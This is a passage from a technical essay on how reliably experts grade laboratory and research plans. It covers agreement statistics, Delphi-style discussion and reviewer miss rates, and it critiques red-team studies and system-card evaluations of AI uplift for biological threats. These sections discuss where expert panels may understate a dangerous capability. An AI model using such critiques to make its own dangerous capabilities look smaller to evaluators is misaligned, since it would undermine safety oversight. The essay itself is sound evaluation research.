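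Each half usually contained one rating, so these figures are close to the correlation between two individual experts. The feasibility figure is almost the same as the single-expert reliability of 0.12 for the short mathematical ideas in the previous section. For all of a proposal's ratings together, the Spearman–Brown formula raises the feasibility figure to 0.219, with a 95% interval of −0.172 to 0.472.

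The feasibility ratings probably weren't pure noise. Three language models scored the same proposals, and their average scores correlated at 0.33 to 0.38 with the experts' averages. That would be unlikely if the experts had scored at random, although both sets of scores might reflect something superficial, such as confident writing.

Yu and colleagues pooled the proposals, so their figures can't show whether experts agreed less about the AI-written ones. Analyzing the two groups separately wouldn't help much, because with 49 proposals in each, the correlations would have to differ by about 0.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

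Experts can disagree a great deal even when the author isn't an AI. AI authorship could still increase disagreement, for instance if fluent prose hides gaps that would be obvious in a clumsy draft. To test this, the same graders would need to score human and AI plans for the same experiments, all in one format.

### Disagreement on principle

Experts may understand a plan and a rubric equally well and still want different things. The best evidence for this comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practicing together, then independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which of four language models had written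 it.

The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was lowest for "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limitations. On that criterion, psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. The counts suggest that this reflects a constant gap between graders, which is enough to make alpha negative when the answers themselves differ little. Grader C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that grader A scored 4, and to 89% of the rest, so C's score hardly depended on A's. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

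The interviews after the scoring explain the gap. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a clear standard consistently, but a statistic alone would have made C look careless.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would resolve this, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view. They are right that training can't show which view is correct, but a rubric could split the criterion into two questions. The first is whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, a matter of fact on which the psychiatrists would probably agree almost every time. The second is whether every answer must do so, which is a policy that the organization responsible for the chatbot can decide before anyone starts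 scoring.

The same thing can happen with experimental plans. One reviewer may reject any plan without a control, while another accepts a plan without one when the task is only to make a frozen stock. It would take a laboratory rule about controls, rather than more careful reading, to resolve their disagreement.

The study also suggests two checks that don't need interviews. One is to compare how strongly each grader's scores on two criteria correlate. The correlation between empathy and boundaries was 0.90 for psychiatrist B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, which suggests that they understood at least one of the criteria differently. The other is to check whether all graders read the scale in the same direction. The paper's methods section makes 5 the best score on every criterion, but its results treat a high score for harm as more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so C was either the strictest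 or the most lenient about harm, depending on which description is right.

Graders disagreed more on high-stakes answers. The three scores were on average 0.60 points from their mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and for answers about hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26), so the pattern is probably real but not large.

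Mental-health advice is very different from laboratory work. The psychiatrists judged single answers to people they knew nothing about, and the effects of such an answer may take months to appear. One of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response." In laboratory work, graders can check whether a bacterial culture grows, so disagreements about whether a protocol is correct should more often have a right answer. The psychiatrists' disagreements are more like those about acceptable risk, where two safety reviewers may agree on every fact about a plan and still reach different verdicts.

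### Written standards and training

Written standards are the obvious remedy for a vague criterion, and some evidence suggests that experts can apply them consistently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for judging how AI systems report the news. The researchers interviewed senior experts about real AI answers, turned the experts' reasoning into rules with examples, and revised the rules where people disagreed. Two other experts, who had not helped write the standards, then applied them independently to new material.

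| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

The 0.69 is imprecise because state-controlled sources were rare in this set. The same question had an alpha of 0.93 on an earlier set of sources.

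Using outside experts was a good choice, because people who write a rubric together may agree through shared understandings they never wrote down. But nobody measured how well similar experts would have agreed without the standards, so we can't tell from the study how much the standards helped. Goldfarb and colleagues did find that AI judges matched the experts much better with expert guidance than without it, but this is evidence about AI judges rather than about agreement between people. Classifying a news source is also a good deal easier than predicting whether an experiment will work.

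In the animal-research reviews, which come from a closer field, expected pain was the only aspect on which committee members didn't significantly disagree. Varga notes that it was also the only one with detailed criteria. Such criteria may reduce disagreement, but the reason could also be that pain is easier to judge than scientific value.

A laboratory could test its own grading standard with four graders and about 30 plans. Two graders would use the standard, and two would use only the names of the criteria. If the pair with the standard agreed much more closely, that would be reasonable evidence in favor of the standard, though the result could still depend on which graders were in each pair. Having the pairs swap roles for a second set of plans would help address this.

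The method for judging neutrality is worth copying for completeness. Experts first classified the user's request, then applied the rule for that type of request. Graders judging completeness could first identify who will follow the plan. If it is a trained technician who is new to the procedure, the rule might be to mark the plan incomplete if the technician would have to ask a question before finishing. A plan that omitted the glycerol concentration would then fail, but one that only omitted an instruction to label the tube would pass. If a robot will follow the plan, either omission would make it incomplete.

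Training should use plans from outside the test set, including a few borderline ones, and graders should then go back to scoring independently. Training is useful only up to a point. Jafari and colleagues warn that after long discussion, matching scores may reflect conformity to the group instead of independent judgment.

Revising a rubric can also raise agreement by removing questions about what matters. Suppose a team replaces "Is this plan complete?" with "Does every incubation have a temperature and a duration?" Graders would agree almost perfectly, but they would pass GPT-4's plan for freezing *E. coli* even though the antibiotic might kill the culture. Goldfarb and colleagues revised their standards when alpha fell below 0.67, which is sensible if the wording was unclear. But the same rule, applied carelessly, would gradually remove every question that is hard to answer.

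Measuring agreement alone can't reveal this problem, so a team that revises its rubric should keep a set of plans with known faults and have graders who haven't seen those plans score them under each version. If agreement rises from 80% to 95% while the graders go from catching nine of ten faults to catching seven, the new rubric is worse for a safety check. Ending every rubric with an open question, such as "Is there any other reason not to run this plan?", also helps. Including the answers in the agreement figure will lower it, but the question lets graders report faults that the rubric's authors didn't think of.

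## How red-team studies score plans and settle disagreement

In a red-team study, people act as adversaries so that researchers can measure how much an AI system would help real ones. The participants often write plans, and experts score how well the plans would work. In one study from early 2024, the research organization RAND had experts score plans, discuss them and score them again. In another from the same period, OpenAI had one expert score answers and a second confirm the scores.

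Both studies scored work by people, some of whom had AI help, so neither shows how experts grade plans that an AI wrote alone. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI, but they tested models from 2023, and those findings are now out of date. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and Anthropic thinks its Claude Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The studies' scoring methods are still more relevant than their findings about AI, because developers still rely on small groups of experts.

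### Eight experts and a two-day meeting

Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, mainly compared plans from 12 teams of three. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a language model. Three extra teams, with different backgrounds, wrote plans too. Four experts in biology scored each plan's biological feasibility and four in security scored its operational feasibility, in three stages:

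1. Each expert scored the plans alone, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).
2. At a two-day meeting, the expert with the lowest score for a plan explained it first and the one with the highest score went second. The others then added points that nobody had raised.
3. The experts submitted new scores, and the study used only these.

This is a version of the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed for collecting expert opinion in rounds. In the classic version, experts stay anonymous and see only a summary of each other's answers between rounds, so nobody defers to a senior or forceful colleague. In this version, though, RAND's experts met in person and could tell from the speaking order who had given the lowest score.

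The wording of the scale could create disagreement by itself. A plan with "only minor flaws" gets a 6, one "free from significant flaws" gets a 7, and one that "lacks major flaws" gets an 8. A plan with only minor flaws arguably fits all three descriptions, so two experts who agreed about every flaw could still score it two points apart.

Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a *viability* score, which is their geometric mean:

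$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

Here $B$ is the biologists' average score and $O$ is the security experts' average. A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, even though the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. Giving the uneven plan a lower viability is sensible because a plan needs both parts to work.

The geometric mean also gives more influence to the experts who score a plan's weaker part. One plan averaged 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was 2.37. An extra point from one biologist would have raised that score by 0.23, compared with only 0.06 for an extra point from one security expert.

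A geometric mean still lets high scores offset low ones too much to be used for approving laboratory plans. A plan with a 1 for correctness and a 9 for feasibility would get a 3, the same as a plan with two 3s. If one fault is enough to stop a plan, the lowest score is a better guide than any average.

### The half-point fall

After the discussion, scores were more than 0.50 points lower on average. This drop was over twice the size of the study's main difference, the 0.22 points by which plans written with AI help scored lower for viability. That difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). Its 95% interval, calculated from the published scores, is about −1.2 to 0.8, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

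If discussion lowered every plan's score equally, the gap between teams with and without AI would stay the same. The gap would change only if discussion lowered one group's scores more, and Mouton and colleagues don't report the fall for each group separately. They also don't state whether the experts knew which teams had AI. Four of the eight experts came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, which supplied all the team members, so some experts might have recognized a colleague's work.

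The fall in scores after discussion matters more for judging individual plans. The plan with the highest viability score, 5.24, came from one of the extra teams, which started and finished late. Only two biologists and two security experts scored it, and they never formally discussed it. The runner-up scored 5.11 after a full discussion. If discussion had lowered the late plan's score by the usual half point, it would have come second. Mouton and colleagues note the different treatment, and the late plan wasn't part of their main comparison.

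A laboratory with a pass mark would have the same problem. If the mark were 4, a plan that scored 4.3 before the reviewers discussed it and 3.8 afterward would pass or fail depending on whether they had met.

### Pooled knowledge or conformity

One explanation for the fall in scores is that the experts learned about flaws they had missed. Suppose each of four biologists has a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. Each would miss it 60% of the time, but all four would miss it only 13% of the time ($0.6^4$). Once someone has described the flaw, everyone can take it into account. It is also easier to point to a flaw than to prove that a plan has none, so discussion would tend to lower scores even if nobody gave in to pressure.

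The other possible explanation is that the experts conformed to the first speaker, who was always the harshest. Conformity toward the middle of the group wouldn't explain the change in the average score, because it would only bring the scores closer together.

Discussion can change scores in the same way whether the first speaker is right or wrong. Suppose four experts start with 3, 5, 5 and 7, and the expert who gave the 3 speaks first. The other three might lower their scores to 4, 4 and 5 because the speaker described a real flaw, or because the speaker was wrong but persuasive and they moved halfway toward the 3.

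The initial scores could have helped show whether the experts changed their scores to conform. Conformity alone can't push a group's average below its lowest initial score, so an average below that score would be evidence of new information or a change in standards. But Mouton and colleagues publish neither the initial scores nor their spread. They write only that the experts were "initially in general agreement on most of the cases" and that discussion led to modest changes.

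"Modest" is debatable. If the experts used whole numbers, an average fall of half a point could mean that half of them lowered their score by a point and the rest kept theirs. The viability scores of the 12 main plans had a standard deviation of only 0.86, so half a point is a large part of the difference between a typical plan and a good one.

The final scores don't show much about agreement either, because they are averages. The one exception is an average of 1.25 from four biologists, which with whole-number scores requires three 1s and a 2. That is close to perfect agreement, but the biologists gave these scores after a discussion that may have produced it.

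Even with the initial scores, the design would leave the question open, because the lowest scorer went first in every discussion and no experts rescored plans without one. Some of the drop in scores might come from reading a plan a second time. Nobody could check whether the lower scores were more accurate either, since the plans could not responsibly be tried out.

A laboratory can run a better test with harmless plans that contain known faults. One group of graders would meet to discuss the plans, with the highest scorer speaking first for a randomly chosen half. A second group would rescore the plans alone, using an anonymous list of the flaws that others had found, without any scores. If the second group's scores fell as much as the first's, new information would be enough to explain the fall. If scores depended on who spoke first, conformity would be the more likely cause. Researchers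 could check the scores against the known faults to see whether either procedure made the graders more accurate.

Mouton and colleagues suggest that future studies save time by discussing only plans with major differences in scores. That would settle the most obvious disputes, but it could also lose much of the benefit of discussion. If three experts give a plan a 6 and the fourth gives it a 5 because of a fatal flaw, the group would skip the discussion because the scores are close, and the other three would never hear about the flaw. It would be better to also discuss any plan in which an expert has reported a specific serious flaw.

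### One score and two checks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant had five research tasks, so there were up to 500 answers to grade.

An expert from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers against a detailed rubric. A second outside expert then confirmed the scores, and a model grader (a language model that applies the rubric) checked them again. The human graders couldn't see who had used GPT-4, though they could sometimes have guessed, because answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer. The RAND study's description is weaker on this point because it doesn't mention blinding.

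OpenAI's rubric gave separate scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. "Accuracy" measured whether an answer included all the key steps, which is closer to what most graders of laboratory plans would call completeness. "Completeness" measured whether the answer gave the practical details needed for those steps.

An answer that missed an early step also lost the points for more advanced steps in the same part of the rubric. This rule is realistic, since later steps rarely matter if an early one fails, but it magnifies disagreement. If a part has four steps worth a point each, two graders who differ only about the first step could give that part 4 and 0.

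As with the suggested scores in *BioMARS 2.0*, the second expert's confirmation isn't an independent score, because she only has to find the proposed number acceptable. Suppose the differences between two experts' independent scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With differences rounded to whole points, the scores would match about 26% of the time. If the second expert objected only to differences of three points or more, she would confirm about 90% of the scores.

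Confirmation can still catch slips, such as a missed page or a misread rubric. The model grader may catch some too, although Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their own automated grader needed more rigorous testing. OpenAI doesn't report how many scores either check changed, or what happened when the model grader disagreed with the experts.

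The study therefore doesn't establish how reliable a single expert's score is. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Random grading errors make real differences harder to detect, and without a reliability figure, readers can't tell how much of the uncertainty came from the grader rather than the participants.

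The grader's strictness matters too, because OpenAI also counted how many answers scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. If a grader scores every answer one point lower, those that would have received an 8 are no longer counted.

### The costly error reverses

Experts in red-team studies and laboratory reviewers both judge whether a plan would work, but the more harmful mistake is different in each case.

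| Mistake | Harmful plan in a red-team study | Ordinary laboratory plan |
|---|---|---|
| The expert rejects a plan that would work | The study understates the risk from AI | A good experiment has to wait |
| The expert accepts a plan that would fail | The study overstates the risk from AI | The laboratory runs a faulty plan |

OpenAI points out that many standard statistical methods are designed to limit false alarms, but in a study of AI risk, a missed danger may do much more harm. The same reasoning applies to the experts who score the plans, since a danger they miss may also do more harm than a false alarm.

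Letting the harshest expert speak first can be a sensible precaution in a laboratory, where it helps bring faults into the open. In a red-team study, the same procedure could lead the group to miss a dangerous plan. If discussion lowered RAND's scores through conformity, the scores understated the danger, which is the more harmful kind of error in such a study.

The two settings also call for different responses to a lone dissenter. If four experts give a harmful plan scores of 2, 2, 3 and 8, the average is below 4, but researchers should find out why the fourth expert scored it so high before they report that the plan is unworkable. If a laboratory plan receives 8, 8, 7 and 2, the 2 needs an explanation.

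Red-team graders and laboratory reviewers should also treat small flaws differently. A red-team grader shouldn't dismiss a plan because of an obvious mistake, since a real attacker might correct it. A laboratory reviewer should send the same kind of mistake back for correction, especially if a robot will follow the plan literally. An expert used to one kind of grading may therefore need new instructions for the other.

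The reversal applies to faults that make an experiment fail or go wrong. If a laboratory reviewer is checking whether someone could misuse a plan, the more serious mistake is the same as in a red-team study.

### What recent system cards disclose

AI developers now publish many of these evaluations in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes three evaluations that involved grading open-ended work on biological or chemical risks.

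| Evaluation | Graders | What they scored | What Anthropic reports about agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | More than a dozen experts for biology, two for chemistry | The model's help, from 0 to 4, and the feasibility of the plan, from 0 to 3 | The median rating for help and some of the spread |
| Protocol trial | Number not given | Written laboratory protocols, on a 96-point rubric | Nothing |
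| Scenario trial | "Multiple" outside experts, working independently | Plans by ten biologists with AI help | Criticisms that graders shared, but no figure |

In the first evaluation, the median rating for help was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. These figures are more informative than an average, but they don't measure agreement between graders. The experts appear to have rated their own sessions with the model, so a 2 and a 3 could reflect different sessions or different standards. At least two experts would have to rate the same transcripts to separate those two explanations.

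One expert raised another problem with self-rated sessions. Several experts had found the model most helpful in areas they knew least about, and this expert warned that they might simply be worse at noticing errors there.

Anthropic's rule for interpreting the ratings does account for the fact that underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. Anthropic would treat the model as possibly having the more dangerous of two capability levels if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. A minority of experts could therefore lead to this conclusion even if the median rating stayed low.

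Panel size matters for this rule. If none of 13 experts gives a 4, the share of similar experts who would give one is probably below about 21% (at 95% confidence), which is under the one-third threshold. Two chemistry experts could not trigger the rule by themselves, because it requires three.

The protocol trial is closest to a laboratory review. Its rubric lists 18 critical failures, each of which would make the procedure fail. People who used Mythos Preview produced protocols with 4.3 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided that fewer than 1.8 would be notable. Graders would have had to record two or three false failures per protocol to hide a notable result, so moderate disagreement among them probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

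Later evaluations seem to rely on even fewer people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological evaluations, agrees with the company's overall conclusion but objects that the conclusion depends heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Even if all three gave the same verdict, up to 63% of similar experts could disagree with them, at the same level of confidence. This is a good reason to recruit more experts, as the review recommends.

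*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same system card, describes the evaluations for the most dangerous capabilities as largely "vibe checks", which it attributes to models getting top scores on the formal tests. If so, agreement between graders matters more than it did in 2024, because the evaluations now depend more on expert judgment.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose. Under this standard, a developer that uses people to grade open-ended answers should report the basic facts about the graders and their agreement, how it recruited them, and how they settled disagreements. If no measure of agreement is suitable, the developer should describe the disagreements instead.

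The standard covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-team studies, though the same disclosures would be useful there. In one of their invented examples of good reporting, graders discuss the answers they disagree about and exclude those they can't settle. Red-team studies need more care with this practice, because an excluded answer could be the most dangerous one.

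*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. For a set of long-form questions about biological risk, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met only 8 of the 22 relevant criteria. For most evaluations, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently before all three discussed it. The paper gives only the final judgments, though the researchers could also have reported how often the first two matched.

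The standard's minimum requirement for reporting agreement is also weak. A developer gets partial credit for stating whether agreement was high, so RAND's remark about "general agreement" would probably qualify. Full credit requires a statistic, but the standard doesn't require it to be calculated from scores given before any discussion. Adding that requirement would be important for a study that scores plans the way RAND did.

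## What one reviewer's approval shows about a plan

*BioMARS 2.0* describes a system that writes laboratory protocols, which a person reviews before anyone uses them. The value of that person's approval depends on their miss rate, which is the share of faulty plans they approve, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of sound plans they reject. Studies of graders rarely report either rate. They report agreement between graders, which puts only loose limits on the miss rate, and no limit if graders overlook the same faults.

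### From miss rates to kappa

Suppose a share $\theta$ of plans is faulty, and a reviewer has a miss rate of $m$ and a false alarm rate of $f$. The share of plans that she rejects is

$$P = \theta(1-m) + (1-\theta)f$$

and the chance that a plan she has approved is faulty is

$$\frac{\theta m}{1-P}$$

Now add a second reviewer with the same two rates. Assume that their mistakes are independent: among faulty plans, and separately among sound ones, one reviewer's verdict gives no clue to the other's. Both then reject a share $\theta(1-m)^2 + (1-\theta)f^2$ of the plans. If their verdicts were completely unrelated, both would reject $P^2$. The difference between these two shares simplifies to $\theta(1-\theta)J^2$, where

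$$J = 1 - m - f$$

$J$ is how much more often a reviewer rejects a faulty plan than a sound one. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who guesses. If the two reviewers' verdicts always matched, the difference would be $P - P^2$. Kappa is the actual difference divided by this maximum:

$$\kappa = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)J^2}{P(1-P)}$$

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, derived this formula for medical diagnosis. In her example, a diagnosis is right for 95% of people who have a disease and 95% of those who don't, an accuracy few medical tests can beat. If 5% of people have the disease, kappa is only 0.448. Yet approval from a reviewer with the same error rates would lower the chance that a plan has a fault from 5% to 0.3%.

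Reviewers with a low kappa can also provide poor protection against faulty plans. The table compares a lenient pair of reviewers with a strict pair when 10% of plans are faulty.

| | Lenient pair | Strict pair |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 17% |
| Plans that each reviewer rejects | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| Percent agreement | 87% | 74% |
| Agreement on failures | 36% | 47% |
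| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Chance of a fault after one approval | 4.5% | 0.7% |

Kappa is the same for both pairs, but a plan approved by a lenient reviewer is more than six times as likely to be faulty as one approved by a strict reviewer. Percent agreement is higher for the lenient pair because they approve nearly everything. But each strict reviewer also rejects about 15 sound plans in every 100, compared with four or five for a lenient reviewer.

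### What two reviewers' verdicts leave open

The rejection rates would distinguish these two pairs, but only for someone who already knew that a tenth of the plans were faulty. A laboratory usually doesn't know that. In the earlier example of two reviewers and 100 plans, both failed three plans and each alone failed another six. If their mistakes are independent, at least two very different situations would produce those counts:

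- There are 27 faulty plans, and each reviewer misses two thirds of them but never rejects a sound one. Both catch three, one of them catches another 12, and both miss the remaining 12. About 20% of the plans that either reviewer approves are faulty.
- There are only two or three faulty plans, and neither reviewer ever misses one. Each rejects 6.6% of the sound plans by mistake. None of the plans they approve is faulty.

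Any miss rate between zero and 67% would also fit the data. The upper limit comes from the 33% agreement on failures. That figure is an average of the rates at which a reviewer rejects faulty and sound plans, so a reviewer who rejects faulty plans more often than sound ones must reject at least 33% of the faulty ones. By the same reasoning, 90% agreement on failures would mean a miss rate of at most 10%, as long as the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

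Knowing how common faults are considerably narrows the range of possible error rates. If 10 of the 100 plans were faulty, the same counts would imply a miss rate of about 47% and a false alarm rate of 4%. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, accept that kappa can indicate accuracy under certain circumstances. They advise researchers to measure a method's reliability in a population like the one they will use it on, so a laboratory could test reviewers on its own submissions.

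Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain the problem by counting unknowns. With two reviewers there are five: each reviewer's own miss rate and false alarm rate, and the share of plans that are faulty. The reviewers' verdicts supply only three independent numbers, because the counts of the four possible verdict pairs must add up to the total number of plans. With three reviewers there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so three is the minimum for estimating all the unknowns without further assumptions.

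In one example, three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They missed an estimated 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the men who had it. The published counts give the first and third radiologists a kappa of 0.59. Those two agreed on 96% of all the men, even though each probably missed about a quarter of those with the condition.

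Treating the majority verdict as the truth lowered the radiologists' measured miss rates to 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. When two of the three miss a case, the majority verdict is that the man is healthy, so their misses aren't counted. A laboratory that judged each reviewer against a panel's majority would undercount misses in the same way.

The better estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Despite the large number of X-rays, only about 90 of the men had the condition. A laboratory with 100 ordinary plans would have far too few faulty ones for this method.

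### Shared blind spots

All of this assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that two reviewers catch the same 60% of faulty plans, miss the other 40%, and reject no sound ones. They always agree, so kappa is 1. If 10% of plans are faulty, one reviewer's approval lowers the chance of a fault to 4.3%, and the other's approval doesn't lower it further. With the same error rates but independent mistakes, kappa would be 0.57, so the rest of their agreement comes from missing the same faults.

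Reviewers can miss the same faults without copying each other or sharing a bad habit, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose each lenient reviewer catches 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, and that half of the faulty plans have an easy fault and half have a hard one. The overall miss rate is still 40%, but kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.39. Anyone who used the formula to work backwards from the higher kappa would overestimate the reviewers.

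Walter and Irwig expect correlated mistakes for this reason, and also because clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. These correlations cause their method to underestimate error rates. If two reviewers trained in the same laboratory overlook the same faults, the method may also make a third reviewer who catches those faults appear to be the inaccurate one.

Four or more reviewers provide enough information to test whether their mistakes look independent, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have little power. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, finds that agreement data sometimes give a direct estimate of accuracy and sometimes only an upper bound, depending on how people arrive at their ratings.

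Shared mistakes also complicate advice about which agreement statistic to use. In *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier simulations comparing these statistics treated raters as independent. People who rate the same patients tend to make related decisions, so the 2024 simulations included that correlation. A better statistic may describe agreement more accurately, but it can't reveal a fault that no rater reported.

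For the same reason, a minimum level of agreement is not enough for a safety check. A kappa of 0.80 would guarantee a miss rate of at most 20% if reviewers' mistakes were independent, but otherwise it guarantees no limit on the miss rate. Caban proposes 0.80 as the minimum when scores decide whether a system is deployed, but also notes that when AI agents are tested on simulated users, a distorted simulation can produce a distorted result that raters agree on perfectly. Similarly, reviewers of a plan all read the same text, and a confident description of an untested step may mislead all of them.

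Automatic checks can raise a reviewer's miss rate while making the laboratory safer. BioMARS 2.0 has software that looks for missing, repeated or reordered steps and inconsistent numbers before the human review. Suppose such software removes every easy fault, which halves the number of faulty plans. The lenient reviewer now sees only the hard faults and misses 70% of them. The number of faulty plans she approves per 100 submissions falls only from 4 to 3.5, because she would have caught most of the easy faults anyway.

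### What disagreement proves

Disagreement gives firmer information than agreement does. If a plan is either faulty or sound and two reviewers reach opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong, they agree. So if $D$ is the share of plans on which they disagree and $w$ is the share that both get wrong,

$$\text{average error rate} = \frac{D}{2} + w$$

We can't calculate $w$ from the verdicts, but it is never negative, so the reviewers' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In the 100-plan example, the reviewers disagree on 12% of the plans, so their average error rate is at least 6%.

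This minimum holds whether or not the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but their actual error rate may be much higher. The lenient pair disagree about 13.4% of plans, so their minimum error rate is 6.7%, and their actual rate is 8.5%. The two reviewers with identical blind spots never disagree, so their minimum is zero, but they are wrong about 4% of all plans.

The minimum also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The 12 disputed plans could all be sound, in which case the disagreements came from excessive caution and not from missed flaws. To find out, a laboratory can have another expert investigate the plans that any reviewer rejected, with enough time to look up references or run a small trial.

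Suppose the expert confirms faults in seven of those 15 plans: the three that both reviewers rejected and two more from each reviewer alone. Reviewer A caught three of the five faulty plans that B found, so A's estimated miss rate is 40%. This is a fairer estimate than the 29% we get by counting A's two misses among all seven plans, because that figure leaves out faults that both reviewers missed. If A caught five faulty plans at a 60% detection rate, the total is $5/0.6$, or about eight, so one or two probably remain among the 85 plans that both approved.

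Walter and Irwig describe this method, called capture–recapture, for estimating how many breast cancers two kinds of screening have missed. It requires the confirmed cases to be real, which is why the extra expert is needed, and it assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same faults, more faults remain than estimated.

### Dependence on who gets the plan

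Even when nobody can tell which reviewer is right, their disagreement shows how much a plan's approval depends on who reviews it. In the 100-plan example, 15 plans would be rejected by at least one reviewer, and the other would approve 12 of those. Each reviewer would reject nine plans, so the laboratory would record the same number of rejections whichever one did all the reviewing, but six of the nine rejected plans would be different.

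The radiologists' verdicts show the same pattern on a larger scale. At least one of the three saw thickening in 179 men, but all three saw it in only 34. For the other 145, the result depended on who read the X-ray. Similarly, in the dog examinations that Kowalska and colleagues reanalyzed, the figures for the left eyes imply that one specialist would have kept seven dogs from breeding and that the other would have cleared six of them.

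One reviewer's approval shows even less about a plan when the author can choose the reviewer or resubmit a rejected plan unchanged to someone else. With enough attempts, all 12 disputed plans would go ahead, and only three other plans would be stopped for good. A laboratory that relies on single approvals should therefore assign reviewers itself and show any new reviewer the earlier rejection.

### Scores near a pass mark

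Some laboratories may ask for a score and approve any plan above a threshold. Kraemer describes a score as the sum of a stable value for the thing scored and a random error. For a plan, the stable value is the average score it would get from a very large number of similar graders.

Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 1 across all plans and a single-grader reliability of 0.40, which is close to the 0.44 that three students reached for feasibility in the study of materials recipes. Error then makes up 60% of the variance, so a single score has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77 points. The average of $k$ independent graders has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.6/k}$. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plan with a long-run average of 3.5 clears a threshold of 4 with probability

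$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{4 - 3.5}{\sqrt{0.6/k}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. That is 26% with one grader and 13% with the average of three.

| Long-run average of the plan | Clears 4 with one grader | Clears 4 with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10% | 1% |
| 3.5 | 26% | 13% |
| 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 74% | 87% |

Extra graders help most with plans that are clearly above or below the threshold. A plan exactly at the threshold has an even chance of approval no matter how many people score it.

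The laboratory sees the score and not the long-run average, so it has to reason in the other direction. High scores are partly luck, and the best estimate of the long-run average lies between the score and the average for all plans. With a reliability of $\rho$, an overall average of $\mu$ and a score of $x$, the estimate is

$$(1-\rho)\mu + \rho x$$

If plans average 3 and one grader gives a plan 4.5, the estimate of that plan's long-run average is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 3.6$. The plan has passed comfortably, but the chance that its long-run average is 4 or more is only about 21%. If 4.5 were the average of three graders' scores, the estimate would be 4.0 and the chance 50%.

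Even a high long-run average doesn't rule out a fault that all the graders overlook.

Inferring a miss rate from kappa can also be misleading. Kraemer shows that if quality is a matter of degree and scores have a reliability of 0.70, turning the scores into pass or fail gives a kappa of at most 0.494. Using the formula for faulty and sound plans, we would attribute that low value to missed faults and false alarms, even though part of the cause is that there is no sharp line between a pass and a fail.

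### Style, care and hazards

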